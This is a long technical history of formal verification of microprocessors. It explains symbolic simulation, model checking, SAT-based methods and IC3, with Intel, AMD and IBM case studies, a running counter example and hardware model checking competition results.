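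A multiplexer shows how this works. It has two data inputs, `a` and `b`, and a selector `s` that decides which of them reaches the output:

```
out = (s && a) || (!s && b)
```

A gate outputs X when its known inputs do not determine the result. 0 AND X is 0, because the unknown input cannot change the output, but 1 AND X is X. Similarly, 1 OR X is 1, 0 OR X is X, and NOT X is X.

To check that the multiplexer passes on `a` when `s` is 1, the engineer sets `s` to 1, `a` to a variable A and `b` to X. The first half of the formula gives A and the second half gives 0 AND X, which is 0, so the output is A. This run proves the property for both values of A and, because `b` was unknown, for both values of `b`. A second run with `s` at 0 covers the case where `b` should be passed on. Each run needs one variable, whereas a direct proof would need three.

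The savings grow with the size of the circuit. For a multiplexer with 64-bit inputs, each run needs 64 variables instead of 129. To check a read from a memory of 1,024 32-bit words, the engineer can use 10 variables for the address and 32 for the word stored there, and leave every other word unknown. That makes 42 variables for a circuit with 32,768 stored bits.

If too many signals are unknown, the simulator can't decide the answer. Suppose the engineer sets both `a` and `b` to A and leaves `s` at X. A real multiplexer must output A, since both inputs are the same. But if A is 1, each half of the formula becomes X, and X OR X is X, because the simulator doesn't track that exactly one of `s` and `!s` is 1. The result is neither a proof nor a counterexample. Replacing the X on `s` with a variable S solves the problem, because (S AND A) OR (NOT S AND A) simplifies to A, but it adds a variable.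 Much of the engineer's work is finding the fewest signals that need variables.

STE also starts with unknown values in the registers, so it does not have to compute the reachable states. However, it can only check statements about a fixed number of clock ticks, of the form "if the inputs do this, then the output does that five ticks later". This suits an adder, but STE cannot prove that an arbiter eventually grants every request.

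### Splitting an adder into cases

Even with unknowns, a floating-point adder could not be verified in a single run. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. Before adding, the circuit shifts the mantissa of the smaller number to the right until the two line up. If the exponents differ by 3, bit 3 of the smaller number's mantissa is added to bit 0 of the other. If they differ by 10, bit 10 is added to bit 0 instead. Decision diagrams stay small only if bits that are added together are next to each other in the variable order, and no single order can do that for every shift.

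Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2001), in *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design*, describe how Intel's engineers divided the problem into several hundred cases, mostly by the difference between the exponents. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers cancels the leading digits, so the engineers split those cases further by the number of leading zeros in the result. A script generated the cases and gave each its own variable order.

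A forgotten case would leave a gap much like the missing cells in the division table. The engineers therefore joined the conditions of all the cases with OR and checked that the result was true for every legal input. This was easy to compute because the conditions were already represented as decision diagrams.

Each case compared the circuit with a reference model, a short program for floating-point addition that the engineers had adapted from a textbook. A mistake in the model could hide the same mistake in the circuit, so they used a theorem prover to show that the model met the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic. For rounding down, for instance, they proved that

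```
result ≤ x + y < result + one unit in the last place
```

where x + y is the exact sum. Combining these steps gave a theorem about the circuit itself, for every precision and rounding mode. It did not cover every operand. The proof assumed that each input was either zero or a normal number, which leaves out infinities and the very small numbers that the standard stores in a special format.

The engineers found most of the hardware bugs during the symbolic runs. Before those runs came a phase they called "wiggling", in which they tried to get the circuit to produce outputs other than X. Documentation was often out of date, so they had to discover which control signals mattered. They recorded the signal names and timings in a separate layer of code. When a later chip used a different layout, they could replace this layer and keep the rest, which in some cases cut the work by up to 80%.

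### From the Pentium Pro to the Pentium 4

Intel applied formal verification to the Pentium Pro, which followed the Pentium in 1995, only retroactively. The Pentium 4 was its first project to plan for large-scale formal verification during design. Bentley explains that proving the whole chip correct was far from feasible, so the team chose the floating-point units and the instruction-decoding logic, where bugs in earlier processors had reached finished chips.

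At tape-out the team had more than 10,000 proofs, which it had to rerun as the RTL changed. The proofs had uncovered over 100 logic bugs, slightly more than 1% of all the logic bugs recorded. Bentley believed that about 20 of them would have escaped every other check before manufacture. In one, a particular combination of operands made the adder signal a carry that had not occurred.

Another was the multiplication bug that random simulation had almost no chance of hitting. When a multiplier rounds up, it needs to know whether any of the digits it cuts off is a 1, and it records this in a "sticky bit". The Pentium 4 set this bit wrongly when the lowest 1 in each operand had at least 14 zeros directly above it and the positions of these two 1s added up to 54. Bentley thought that either bug could have led to a recall like the Pentium's.

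Schubert's 2003 paper *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* gave slightly different totals of some 14,000 specifications and 18 critical bugs found before the first chips arrived. Intel had aimed to verify the most critical 25% of properties in two thirds of the chip, and exceeded that goal. It verified properties in the remaining third after the first chips came back.

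The engineers verified the multiplier in two parts. The first part of the circuit produces partial products, the rows that a person writes down in long multiplication, and the second adds them up and rounds. The engineers used STE to prove that the partial products were right for the given inputs, and separately that the rounded result was right for the given partial products. They then combined the two results with a theorem prover, so they did not have to build a diagram of the whole product.

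Outside arithmetic, Intel mostly used a conventional model checker that could handle only a few hundred inputs and stored bits at a time. Engineers split larger properties by hand into many small ones, each resting on assumptions that had to be proved elsewhere. One proof about clearing cancelled instructions from the memory unit took three person-years. The proof that the scheduler always picks a ready instruction needed hundreds of sub-properties, which often broke when designers changed the RTL.

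The effort found errors that were hard to foresee. One was a deadlock 21 clock cycles deep, caused by several designers' blocks waiting for one another's resources. Generalised STE, an extension of STE to unlimited time, later made it possible to prove a stronger property of the scheduler, that it always picks the oldest ready instruction, without the hundreds of pieces needed earlier. Engineers used the same method to move the proof about cancelled instructions to a second derivative chip in 1.5 person-quarters.

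Schubert reported that by 2003 nobody had found a design error in any part of the Pentium 4 that the team had formally verified. That is good evidence for the proofs, since the chip had been on sale for more than two years. It is weaker evidence about the chip as a whole, because most of the design had no full proof. The number of bugs was also growing faster than the formal programme. Schubert counted 800 logic bugs found before manufacture for the Pentium, 2,240 for the Pentium Pro and 7,855 for the Pentium 4, and projected 25,000 for the next generation.

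### AMD's proofs with ACL2

AMD relied on theorem proving, using ACL2, a prover from the University of Texas. ACL2's logic is also a programming language, a subset of Lisp. Engineers describe a circuit as a program, state a theorem about it, and guide the prover to a proof through a series of lemmas. AMD first used ACL2 in the mid-1990s, on the division routine of its K5 processor.

A proof about the Athlon was useful only if the logic matched the RTL, and the complicated rules of commercial hardware languages made that hard to ensure. AMD had developed its own RTL language, simple enough to have an exact mathematical meaning, and wrote a program that translated designs from it into ACL2. In *A Case Study in Formal Verification of Register-Transfer Logic with ACL2*, Russinoff (2000) used this translator to prove that the Athlon's floating-point adder complied with the IEEE standard.

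Intel's adder proof had needed hundreds of cases and variable orders because a program was searching through bit patterns. In ACL2, one lemma about shifting a number by k places can hold for every k, but writing such lemmas takes skilled people's time. The result also depends on the design being translated correctly into ACL2, which engineers can test by running the ACL2 version and comparing its outputs with those of ordinary simulation.

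### IBM's RuleBase and the early POWER processors

IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, Israel, built a model checker called RuleBase for designers and verification engineers who were not specialists in logic. It also developed a property language, Sugar, which became the basis of PSL, a standard that many commercial tools later adopted. According to Paruthi's *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification*, IBM first used model checking on a processor in 1996, as an experiment on the POWER3. The POWER4 had a larger and better-defined programme. On both chips, engineers could check only small pieces of logic, and for each they had to write complicated assumptions about how the neighbouring logic would behave.

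IBM's POWER4 had 174 million transistors and 1.5 million lines of source code. According to Baumgartner's *Integrating FV Into Main-Stream Verification* (2006), model checking with decision diagrams tended to run out of memory above a few hundred state variables. The formal team was much smaller than the simulation team and could not work on every component, so it took on the logic that was most complex or hardest to test. It also helped track down bugs that turned up late.

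Baumgartner also says that the way the source code was written made it hard to verify. IBM's equivalence checking required the registers in the RTL to match those in the circuit one to one. Designers therefore had to write circuit details, such as self-test wiring and duplicated queues, into the RTL, which obscured its purpose. The RTL for one floating-point unit took 15,000 lines, while a reference model for it took 500.

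One IBM team reported applying equivalence checking and model checking to about 40 design components, including parts of the instruction and floating-point units, the memory subsystem and the input/output chips. The team found more than 200 design flaws, with at least one in almost every component, and estimated that simulation would have missed 15% of them. The project was most likely the POWER4, since the POWER3 work was experimental and much smaller.

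Fifteen percent of 200 bugs is about 30, a share similar to Intel's 20 out of just over 100. Nobody can observe such a figure directly, because a company does not design the same chip both with and without formal verification. Engineers usually judge for each bug whether the simulation tests would have produced the events that trigger it. Schubert says senior experts on the project made that judgement at Intel. Engineers can calculate the odds for an arithmetic bug, as Bentley did for the multiplier, but they have to rely on experience for a deadlock.

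The percentage also depends on timing. If the formal team starts early, it finds many simple bugs that simulation would have caught a month later, and the share falls. If it starts after simulation has stopped finding bugs, the share can approach 100%. Malka and Ziv, in *Design Reliability*, used the rate at which testers found bugs in two PowerPC processors to predict how many remained, but discovery rates don't show which method would have found a particular bug. The firmest evidence in IBM's account is that some of the flaws had gone undetected through one to two years of simulation.

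## 1999–2025: From listing states to finding inductive proofs

### Satisfiability solvers

From 1999 on, model checkers increasingly replaced decision diagrams, which often ran out of memory, with satisfiability (SAT) solvers. A SAT solver is a program that either finds values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

Solvers work on a list of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with OR, and a solution has to make every clause true. The solver sets one variable, works out which other values follow, and repeats this until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the choices that caused it. For example, if the clauses are "a or b" and "not a or b" and the solver sets b to 0, the first clause requires a to be 1 and the second requires it to be 0, so the solver adds the clause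 "b". Satisfiability is NP-complete, and no known solver is fast on every formula. Biere and Kröning, in *SAT Based Model Checking*, list two breakthroughs that made solvers practical: recording clauses in this way (1996) and a better rule for choosing the next variable (2001).

A solver has to find only one solution, so it can handle formulas whose full set of solutions would need an enormous diagram. But it does not return the set of reachable states that the older model checkers worked with. Researchers therefore searched instead for a short run that violates the property and, if there was none, for an inductive invariant that rules out a violation. An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at reset and stays true after every permitted step.

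The three-bit counter from the early search algorithm, with its bits c2, c1 and c0, can show how each method works:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset || c == 5) c <= 0;
  else                 c <= c + 1;
```

The property P is that the counter never equals 7. The counter cannot reach 6 or 7, but if it held 6 it would go to 7, and if it held 7 it would overflow to 0.

### Bounded model checking

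By 1997, Biere and Kröning recall, progress with decision diagrams had stalled, and Edmund Clarke hired Armin Biere and Yunshan Zhu as postdoctoral researchers to use SAT for model checking. They struggled for ten months. Then Alessandro Cimatti came to Pittsburgh for an AI conference, and over lunch the group noticed that researchers in AI planning did not worry about completeness, the guarantee that a search misses nothing. The theory took one afternoon, and the program and its tests took another three months.

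Their method, bounded model checking, looks for a violation within k ticks of reset:

```
I(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ T(s1,s2) ∧ ... ∧ T(s(k−1),sk)
      ∧ ( ¬P(s0) ∨ ¬P(s1) ∨ ... ∨ ¬P(sk) )
```

I means that s0 is a reset state, and each T means that one state follows another in a single tick. The last part means that the property fails in at least one of the states. For the counter, this formula has no solution at any k. If the designer had forgotten the return to 0, the formula would have no solution for k up to 6, and at k = 7 the solver would return the run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. If a tool raises k one tick at a time, the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one.

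For a liveness property, the formula describes a path on which the awaited event never occurs and the last state leads back to an earlier one.

Bounded model checking finds bugs quickly because the solver can stop at the first solution. The formula contains both the reset state and the violation, so the solver can work from both ends instead of outwards through all the states. It has one copy of the design for each of the k clock cycles, so its size grows in proportion to k.

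If the formula has no solution, the result is a bounded proof, which covers only the ticks up to k. In principle, a large enough bound gives a full proof. Every reachable value of the small counter lies within five ticks of reset, so a check up to k = 5 covers them all. But the necessary bound is hard to compute and can be enormous. Few researchers expect that a short formula can express reachability in general, because satisfiability is in NP, while deciding whether a circuit can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. Biere and Kröning say that the group had not taken this into account, and that doing so might have kept them from trying.

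Academics objected that bounded model checking was incomplete, but industry adopted it immediately. The survey *Bounded Model Checking* credits it with finding many errors in complex systems that competing techniques could not handle. At Intel, Kaivola and colleagues described it as a very successful way of finding bugs in targeted areas, in contrast to the thorough, laborious proofs that most of their work required.

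### Induction over one step and over several

A full proof by induction needs two checks, both about the design's immediate behaviour:

```
I ⇒ P           P is true at reset
P ∧ T ⇒ P'      if P is true now, it is true after the next tick
```

The solver searches for an exception to each. Neither formula refers to the reachable states, so neither grows with the length of a run.

For the counter, the first check succeeds because 0 is not 7. The second fails because 6 satisfies the property and leads to 7, so the solver returns 6 even though the counter can never reach it. Model-checking researchers call such a state a counterexample to induction. It shows that the property is too weak to be proved by induction on its own, but does not show that the design has a bug.

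One remedy is k-induction, which Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck published in 2000. The tool checks that whenever the property holds for k ticks in a row, it also holds at the next. It also uses bounded model checking to confirm that the property holds in the first k states after reset. With k = 2, an exception to the first check would be three consecutive states of which only the last is 7. The middle state would have to be 6. No state leads to 6, because 5 goes to 0, so the proof succeeds.

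Induction can still fail at every k. Suppose the counter also had a pause input that kept its value unchanged. Then 6 repeated any number of times, followed by 7, would be a valid run. The usual solution is to require that all states in the run differ, which makes k = 2 work again. With this requirement, some k is sufficient for every true safety property, but Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, warns that it can be prohibitively large.

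Another remedy is to strengthen the property. The statement "never 6" passes both checks by itself because no state leads to 6. Once the tool has proved it, the solver can no longer use 6 as a counterexample to "never 7", so that statement passes too. Together, the two statements form an inductive invariant. Engineers often write such helper assertions by hand, but the methods described next search for them automatically.

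### Interpolation and abstraction

McMillan proposed a way to extract invariants from failed bug searches in 2003. It uses a theorem of logic: if two formulas A and B contradict each other, there is a third formula Q that follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only variables that A and B share. Q is called an interpolant, and a tool can compute it from the solver's proof of the contradiction. McMillan cut the bounded formula after the first tick:

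```
A:  s0 is a reset state, and s1 follows s0
B:  P is false in s1 or in its successor s2
```

The shared variables are the bits of s1. Q is true for every state that can follow reset and false for every state within one tick of a violation, so for the counter it must include 1 and exclude 6 and 7. The tool might obtain "c2 is 0", which allows 0 to 3. It then repeats the check with this set in place of the reset states. The new interpolant must include 1 to 4 and again exclude 6 and 7. One that fits is "c2 and c1 are not both 1", which allows 0 to 5. Since those values lead only to one another, the tool has an inductive invariant after two rounds, while the exact search needed six.

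If B had covered only s1, the first interpolant could have been "not 7", which includes 6. In the next round the solver would have found the step from 6 to 7. That step could mean either that the design has a bug or that Q was too broad, so the tool starts again with a longer B. The formulas can become large after many restarts.

Abstraction refinement reduces the design instead. The tool removes some registers and lets the signals they supplied take any value at each tick. Every run of the full design is still possible, so a proof about the reduced design also holds for the full one. A counterexample, however, may depend on a value that the removed registers would never supply. The tool replays it on the full design and, if the full design cannot reproduce it, restores some of the removed logic.

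If the tool removes c0 from the counter, the other two bits, read as a two-bit number, can be 0, 1 or 2, but never 3. The value 7 needs a 3 there, so the proof succeeds with two bits. If the tool removes c1 instead, it finds the run 0, 3, 4, 7, because c1 can now take any value at each step. The real counter goes from 0 to 1, not to 3, so the tool has to put c1 back. In a large design, a property may depend on only a small part of the registers, and removing the rest can make the proof much easier.

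### IC3

Aaron Bradley's IC3 algorithm builds an invariant out of many small clauses. He had first tried to find clauses one at a time, each inductive given the ones before. This can get stuck because some statements are inductive only together. For example, let x and y both start at 1, and let each become x + y at every step. The statement "x is at least 0" can fail after one step if y is negative, and "y is at least 1" can fail if x is negative, but if both hold, both still hold after the next step. IC3 avoids the problem by first accepting clauses that hold for a limited number of steps. *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced the algorithm, which others soon reimplemented under the name property directed reachability (PDR).

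IC3 keeps a sequence of frames, F0, F1, F2 and so on. Each frame is a list of clauses describing a set of states. The set for F3 contains every state that the design can reach within three ticks, and usually some that it cannot reach. F0 contains exactly the reset states, each later frame contains the one before it, and every successor of a state in one frame lies in the next. In the now common form of the algorithm, a new frame starts without clauses and so allows every state. The tool then works as follows:

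1. Search the newest frame for a state that violates the property. If there is none, go to step 4.
2. Try to block the state, which means removing it from its frame. Check whether some other state in the previous frame leads to it. If so, block that state first, one frame earlier. If the chain of predecessors arrives at a reset state, it is a counterexample.
3. If the state has no such predecessor, generalise. Start with the clause that excludes only this state, and remove parts of the clause one by one so that it excludes more states. Keep each removal only if the clause is still true at reset and no state that the clause and the previous frame allow leads to an excluded one. Add the result to this frame and all earlier ones after F0, and return to step 1.
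4. Open a new frame and push the clauses forward. Copy a clause from one frame to the next if it must still hold one tick later. If two neighbouring frames now have the same clauses, stop, because the property holds. Otherwise return to step 1.

On the counter, F1 at first allows all eight values, including 7. F0 contains only 0, which leads to 1, so nothing in F0 leads to 7. The clause "c2, c1 and c0 are not all 1" excludes only 7. The tool drops c0 from the clause, which then also excludes 6, and then drops c1, so that 4 and 5 are excluded too. The remaining clause, "c2 is 0", holds through the first tick but not for every value the counter reaches later.

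The tool opens F2 and tries to push this clause forward. The push fails because F1 contains 3, which leads to 4. F2 therefore still allows 7, and the tool has to block it again. It can now drop c0 but not c1, because the clause would then exclude 4, which has a predecessor in F1. The resulting clause is "c2 and c1 are not both 1". The tool opens F3, and this time the push succeeds because states 0 to 5 lead only to one another.

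| After this step | F1 allows | F2 allows | F3 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 7 in F1 | 0–3 | | |
| Block 7 in F2 | 0–3 | 0–5 | |
| Push clauses to F3 | 0–3 | 0–5 | 0–5 |

F2 and F3 now match, so the tool stops. Every successor of a state in F2 lies in F3, the same set, so the counter can never leave it. Bradley's original program assumes the property in every frame after F0, so its first search would return 6, the state just before the violation, and it would immediately find the same clause.

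IC3 can also find bugs. It uses its frames to estimate how far each state on a path to a violation is from reset, and pursues the nearest one first. Bradley says bounded model checking usually finds bugs faster, but that industrial users have found deep bugs with IC3 that other formal methods missed. For liveness, he and three colleagues built FAIR, an algorithm that looks for a loop that breaks the property and calls IC3 to check whether the design can get from one state of the loop to the next. If the design cannot, the resulting invariant acts as a barrier that the design can cross in only one direction, so FAIR limits its later searches to one side.

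### Why larger designs became feasible, and why the worst case remains

A 32-bit version of the counter shows how differently the methods scale. It returns to 0 after 3,221,225,471, and the property is that its bits are never all 1. As in the small counter, the top two bits are never both 1, and this clause alone is an inductive invariant. If IC3 removes the low bits first when it generalises, it finishes in three frames, as before. An exact search would need about 3.2 billion rounds. Simple k-induction would need k to exceed a billion, because a long chain of unreachable values leads up to the forbidden one.

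IC3 therefore does not depend directly on the number of states or the distance from reset. Its clauses describe only what the property requires, while a diagram of the reachable states has to represent the whole set. Each query covers a single clock cycle, so the solver never holds many copies of the design in memory. Bradley reports that a typical run on a nontrivial problem makes tens of thousands of these queries and produces hundreds or thousands of clauses. The queries were easy enough for him to use an outdated solver.

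On the same counter, a tool that removed the high bits first could need far more frames, because clauses about the low bits stop holding after a few ticks. Bradley's proof that IC3 always terminates gives an upper bound of 2^n + 1 rounds for a design with n stored bits, and each round adds a frame.

Some invariants cannot be written as a short list of clauses over a design's registers. Suppose a property depends on a 32-bit register always holding an even number of 1s. Expressing this over the register's bits takes a separate clause for each of the 2,147,483,648 values with an odd number of 1s. If some gate in the design already computes this parity, a single clause about the gate's output is enough, and newer versions of IC3 can use such internal signals. Su, Yang and colleagues tested this on 840 benchmark problems in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025). Using internal signals solved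 12 problems that none of their other settings could, but the total number solved fell from 606 to 564 because the solver had more variables to handle.

### The Hardware Model Checking Competition

Since 2007, researchers have measured progress in the Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC). Each tool gets one hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per problem, and the tool that finds a proof or a counterexample for the most problems wins.

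The Hardware Model Checking Competition uses only public benchmarks, so its results are only indirect evidence about confidential commercial designs. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 of the 319 bit-level problems in 2024 were new. The new problems came from three groups and included safety properties of open-source processor cores, equivalence checks and translated software verification problems.

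Contest results are also hard to compare from year to year. In 2025 the organisers started from 20,532 problems, discarded those that every entrant solved within ten seconds, and drew a sample from the rest, with a limit on how many could come from one source. A rising share of solved problems can reflect an easier sample, so comparing an old and a new tool on the same set is safer. ABC, which had dominated the bit-level contest since 2008, won in 2020. The contest was not held again until 2024, when rIC3, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, won. rIC3 won again in 2025.

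| Problem set | Problems | Solved by ABC, 2020 version | Solved by rIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 324 | 261 | 297 |
| 2024 | 319 | 227 | 243 |
| 2025 | 330 | 255 | 274 |

The figures for the first two sets are from Froleyks and colleagues, who ran both tools on the 2020 competition's computers. Those for 2025 are the official results from Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*. Four to five years of work on the algorithms added 16 to 36 solved problems per set. Faster computers helped less. The official 2024 machines had clocks more than twice as fast, but rIC3 solved 248 problems on them (HWMCC 2024), only five more than on the 2020 machines.

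Since 2024, the competition has also required each proof in the bit-level safety track to come with a certificate, a second circuit whose property is an inductive invariant. Before then, counterexamples were easy to check by simulation, but tools could report proofs without any evidence. An independent program uses a SAT solver to check five conditions on the certificate. Two ensure that the second circuit can follow every run of the original, one ensures that its property implies the original property, and two ensure that its property is true at reset and preserved by every step. For the counter, the certificate could be the counter itself with the property "c2 and c1 are not both 1".

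Froleyks and colleagues report that every tool produced invalid certificates when the organisers first tested them on randomly generated circuits. Even after the developers repaired their tools, 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the 2024 competition were wrong. SuperCAR produced 20 of these, all supposed counterexamples, including eight for designs that other tools had proved safe. A false counterexample would waste an engineer's time, but a false proof could let a bug through to manufacture. An invalid certificate does not always mean a wrong answer, though, since the tool may have made a mistake only in writing the certificate.

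Checking the certificates added 34% to rIC3's total running time in 2024. All of rIC3's 274 answers in 2025 passed the check. ABC took part outside the ranking and gave no certificates for its 167 proofs. Nobody has yet verified the checking program itself, though Froleyks and colleagues name this as a goal.

The winning version of rIC3 runs 16 configurations at once and takes the first answer. Eleven use IC3 with different settings, four use bounded model checking and one uses k-induction. Such a portfolio works well because small changes can greatly alter IC3's running time. Bradley found that replacing the solver or altering it slightly could change performance greatly, even when the average query took the same time. Su and colleagues also wrote their own solver for IC3's small queries. A single rIC3 engine solved 606 of the 840 problems with this solver and 564 with a general-purpose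 one.

rIC3 remains weak at arithmetic because it treats a 32-bit number as 32 separate bits. It also cannot handle designs whose memories the benchmark describes as arrays, since translating every memory cell into bits can make the problem grow enormously. In 2025, rIC3 won the bit-level safety track and the word-level track without arrays. Pono, which keeps words and arrays intact, won the track with arrays but solved only 165 of its 310 problems. The tool nuXmv solved 220 of 264 liveness problems. Preiner and colleagues report that 86 of 594 bit-level problems and 171 of 640 word-level problems were not solved by any entrant.

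### Adaptive and parallel IC3 in 2026

Much of the recent work concerns step 3 of the algorithm. If the tool removes too much from a clause, the clause holds for only a few ticks and the tool cannot push it forward, like "c2 is 0" in the counter. If it removes too little, it has to block many similar states separately. *A-IC3* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses among seven strategies, ranging from quick removal to a long search for further states to block. After each clause, it scores the strategy it used by how much shorter the clause became and how many frames forward the tool pushed it, and favours strategies that scored well in similar situations.

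A-IC3 solved 653 of 914 competition problems, with one thread and an hour for each. Standard rIC3 solved 603, and two stronger fixed strategies solved 629 and 627. A-IC3 still left more than a quarter of the problems unsolved. Zhou and colleagues avoided neural networks, which others had used to predict good clauses, because a tool may have to choose a strategy millions of times in one run.

Running more engines in parallel also helps less than one might hope. In *Beyond Lemma Sharing*, a study from Huawei's Swiss subsidiary, Vlačić (2026) had several rIC3 engines send each other the clauses they found. The engines still duplicated a lot of work because each shared a clause only after pushing it forward successfully. In the counter, every engine would have to find out separately that "c2 is 0" fails one tick later. Vlačić therefore made the engines share failed pushes too.

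He tested this on 153 problems from the 2025 competition that had taken a plain portfolio of 16 engines more than ten seconds. With 16 engines sharing both successes and failures, the total running time fell by a factor of 2.23. With 64 engines the factor was only 2.55, and 25 problems still timed out. Another scheme, in which a controller handed out the states to block, reached a factor of only about 1.55 with 64 engines, and Vlačić had no convincing explanation for the gap. The 153 problems leave out those that none of his configurations solved, so the speedups don't cover the hardest part of the benchmark.

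## 2004–2010: Proof as the main check on Intel's Core i7 and IBM's POWER7

On the Pentium 4, Intel's engineers had added proofs to a full programme of simulation. On the Core i7, which went on sale in 2008, they made proof the main check on one large part of the processor and dropped most of the testing of that part. IBM used model checking more widely on its POWER7 (2010) than on any earlier chip, but continued to use simulation as well.

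### The execution cluster

A core in this family of Intel processors has four large parts, which Intel calls clusters. The front end fetches a program's instructions and translates them into microinstructions, the simpler commands that the hardware carries out. The out-of-order cluster decides when each microinstruction runs, the memory cluster loads and stores data, and the execution cluster does the computing. In the Core i7, the execution cluster implements more than 2,700 different microinstructions, from integer addition to floating-point division. It also calculates memory addresses and detects wrongly predicted branches. A cluster usually has a few hundred thousand lines of RTL.

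Intel's decision to rely on proof for the Core i7 grew out of two earlier projects. On the Pentium 4, the formal team began to verify the execution cluster as a whole instead of unit by unit. Clusters are the smallest parts of the processor with clean, well-documented interfaces, and Intel's testers also worked at that level, so the two groups could compare coverage. On the Core 2, the engineers extended the proofs from floating-point arithmetic to almost all of the cluster's datapaths, which are the circuits that compute results, as distinct from the control logic that directs them. Testers and formal verifiers worked in one team for the first time, and they cut back simulation where proofs covered the design.

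The Core i7 project began with separate teams again. Kaivola and colleagues recount that Intel decided to wind down testing of the execution cluster while designers were still writing the RTL. Intel normally tests first with easy inputs to show that the basic functions work, then with hard inputs to stress rare cases, and finally with coverage-driven testing. On this project, the team used easy inputs extensively and hard inputs moderately, and dropped coverage-driven testing. It also used simulation temporarily where proofs were running late.

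Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, a team about the same size as an ordinary testing team for one cluster or slightly larger. The work took about twenty person-years in total. Their main method was symbolic trajectory evaluation (STE), a form of symbolic simulation with unknown values that Intel had relied on since the 1990s. Because the RTL kept changing, the team reran a representative selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week. The nightly runs caught most of the design errors. The proof runs took a fraction of the computing time of a normal simulation suite.

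### One theorem per microinstruction

For each microinstruction `op`, and each port `p` through which the processor can issue it, the engineers proved a statement of this form:

```
Start(op,p) ∧ Outside(op,p) ∧ Inside(op,p)  ⇒  result(p) = spec(op, data(p))
```

On the right, `data(p)` is the data the microinstruction receives, `result(p)` is the result the circuit writes back some ticks later, and `spec` is a short program that computes the correct result. The conditions are on the left. `Start` means that the microinstruction starts on that port at a given tick. `Outside` contains assumptions about the cluster's surroundings, for example that the memory cluster delivers data at the agreed time. `Inside` contains assumptions about the cluster's own registers, for example that no older microinstruction is still using the wires that carry the result. If the conditions hold, the result is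 correct for every possible value of the data.

Much of the work went into writing `spec`. Intel's public description of its instructions fills two volumes and leaves some results undefined. Old software may depend on what earlier chips did in those cases, so the true requirement was often stricter than the published one. Many microinstructions correspond to no public instruction and lacked precise documentation.

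STE could verify most microinstructions in a single run, but the team split additions into cases, as in earlier Intel projects, and broke multiplication, division and square root into stages. A group of new text-processing instructions also needed special treatment, as did most address calculations, because they read from a small memory inside the cluster.

### An invariant with 800 parts

The assumptions in `Inside` concern the cluster itself, so the engineers had to prove them too. They wrote an inductive invariant `I` for the whole cluster and showed, for every microinstruction and port, that

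```
Start(op,p) ∧ Outside(op,p) ∧ I ∧ Inputs  ⇒  Inside(op,p)
```

`Inputs` is a further assumption about the signals entering the cluster. They then showed that `I` is true once the circuit has finished its reset sequence, and that every clock tick preserves it. These two results remove `Inside` from the first theorem, so each microinstruction gives the right result as long as the rest of the chip satisfies `Outside` and `Inputs`.

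The invariant had roughly 800 parts, mainly because the Core i7 saves power by stopping the clocks of idle circuits. Suppose that two control signals entering the cluster are never both 1, and that two registers on the same clock store them. If the clock always runs, the registers hold the inputs from one tick ago, and STE can derive from the input assumption that they are never both 1. If the clock can stop, the registers may hold values from thousands of ticks ago, and STE cannot derive this because it starts with unknown values in the registers. The engineer has to notice that the invariant needs the condition "these two registers are never both 1" and add it. The condition is easy to prove, since a running clock loads legal values and a stopped clock keeps them.

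People found these statements by hand. Kaivola and colleagues say this was one of the two hardest parts of the job, along with understanding why decision diagrams grew during a computation, and call both skills "something of a black art".

Two more sets of proofs covered how data moves between microinstructions. A result often goes straight to the next microinstruction that needs it, without waiting for the register file. The bypass proofs showed that each execution unit receives either the correct forwarded result or the value read from the register file. The state proofs dealt with registers inside the cluster, such as the one that holds the rounding mode. A register must change correctly when a microinstruction updates it and must otherwise keep its value. No microinstruction may read it while an update is in progress.

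The team had finished the datapath and control proofs by tape-out. It completed some of the bypass proofs and most of the state proofs after tape-out but before the design was ready for production.

### Checking the assumptions in simulation

A proof about one cluster is reliable only if its assumptions about the others are true. Intel therefore automatically translated every such assumption into a checker, a small program that watches the relevant signals during simulation and reports violations. The checkers ran during full-chip tests that other teams were already running. In those tests, the real front end and memory cluster drove the execution cluster's inputs, so a false assumption could show up as a violation.

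A violation could mean that the assumption was too strict, in which case the engineers weakened it and repeated the proof, or that a neighbouring part of the chip was behaving incorrectly. *Assume-Guarantee Validation for STE Properties within an SVA Environment* (Melham, Khasidashvili and Gavrielov, 2009) describes a similar method for finding both problems, also used with large proofs about execution clusters. The state proofs also produced useful checkers, because they required the team to specify exactly how far apart certain microinstructions had to be. Simulation could then detect microcode that issued them too close together.

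Kaivola and colleagues found the checkers extremely useful and refined many assumptions because of them. But the checkers could test assumptions only against the behavior reached in simulation, which covered a few minutes of the chip's running time. They would probably have missed an assumption that fails once in an hour of real operation.

### Five missed errors

Three errors in the execution cluster reached manufactured chips and had to be fixed before production. Before tape-out, full-chip simulation caught two others that the proofs should have found first.

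| Error | Found in | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing forwarded data that looked like negative infinity signalled a wrong event | Silicon | The specification left the condition for the event open |
| When both threads announced at the same moment whether they were in 64-bit mode, the cluster stored one thread's value for both | Silicon | Nobody had yet verified this logic at tape-out |
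| Some loads across the edge of the legal address range raised the wrong kind of fault | Silicon | The cluster obeyed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself was wrong |
| Some exact results that were too small for the normal format raised the flag for an inexact result | Full-chip simulation | The RTL and the specification both came from an earlier project, and both missed an intended change |
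| Reading certain stored constants corrupted the flags of the next comparison | Full-chip simulation | The control proofs for this logic were not yet done |

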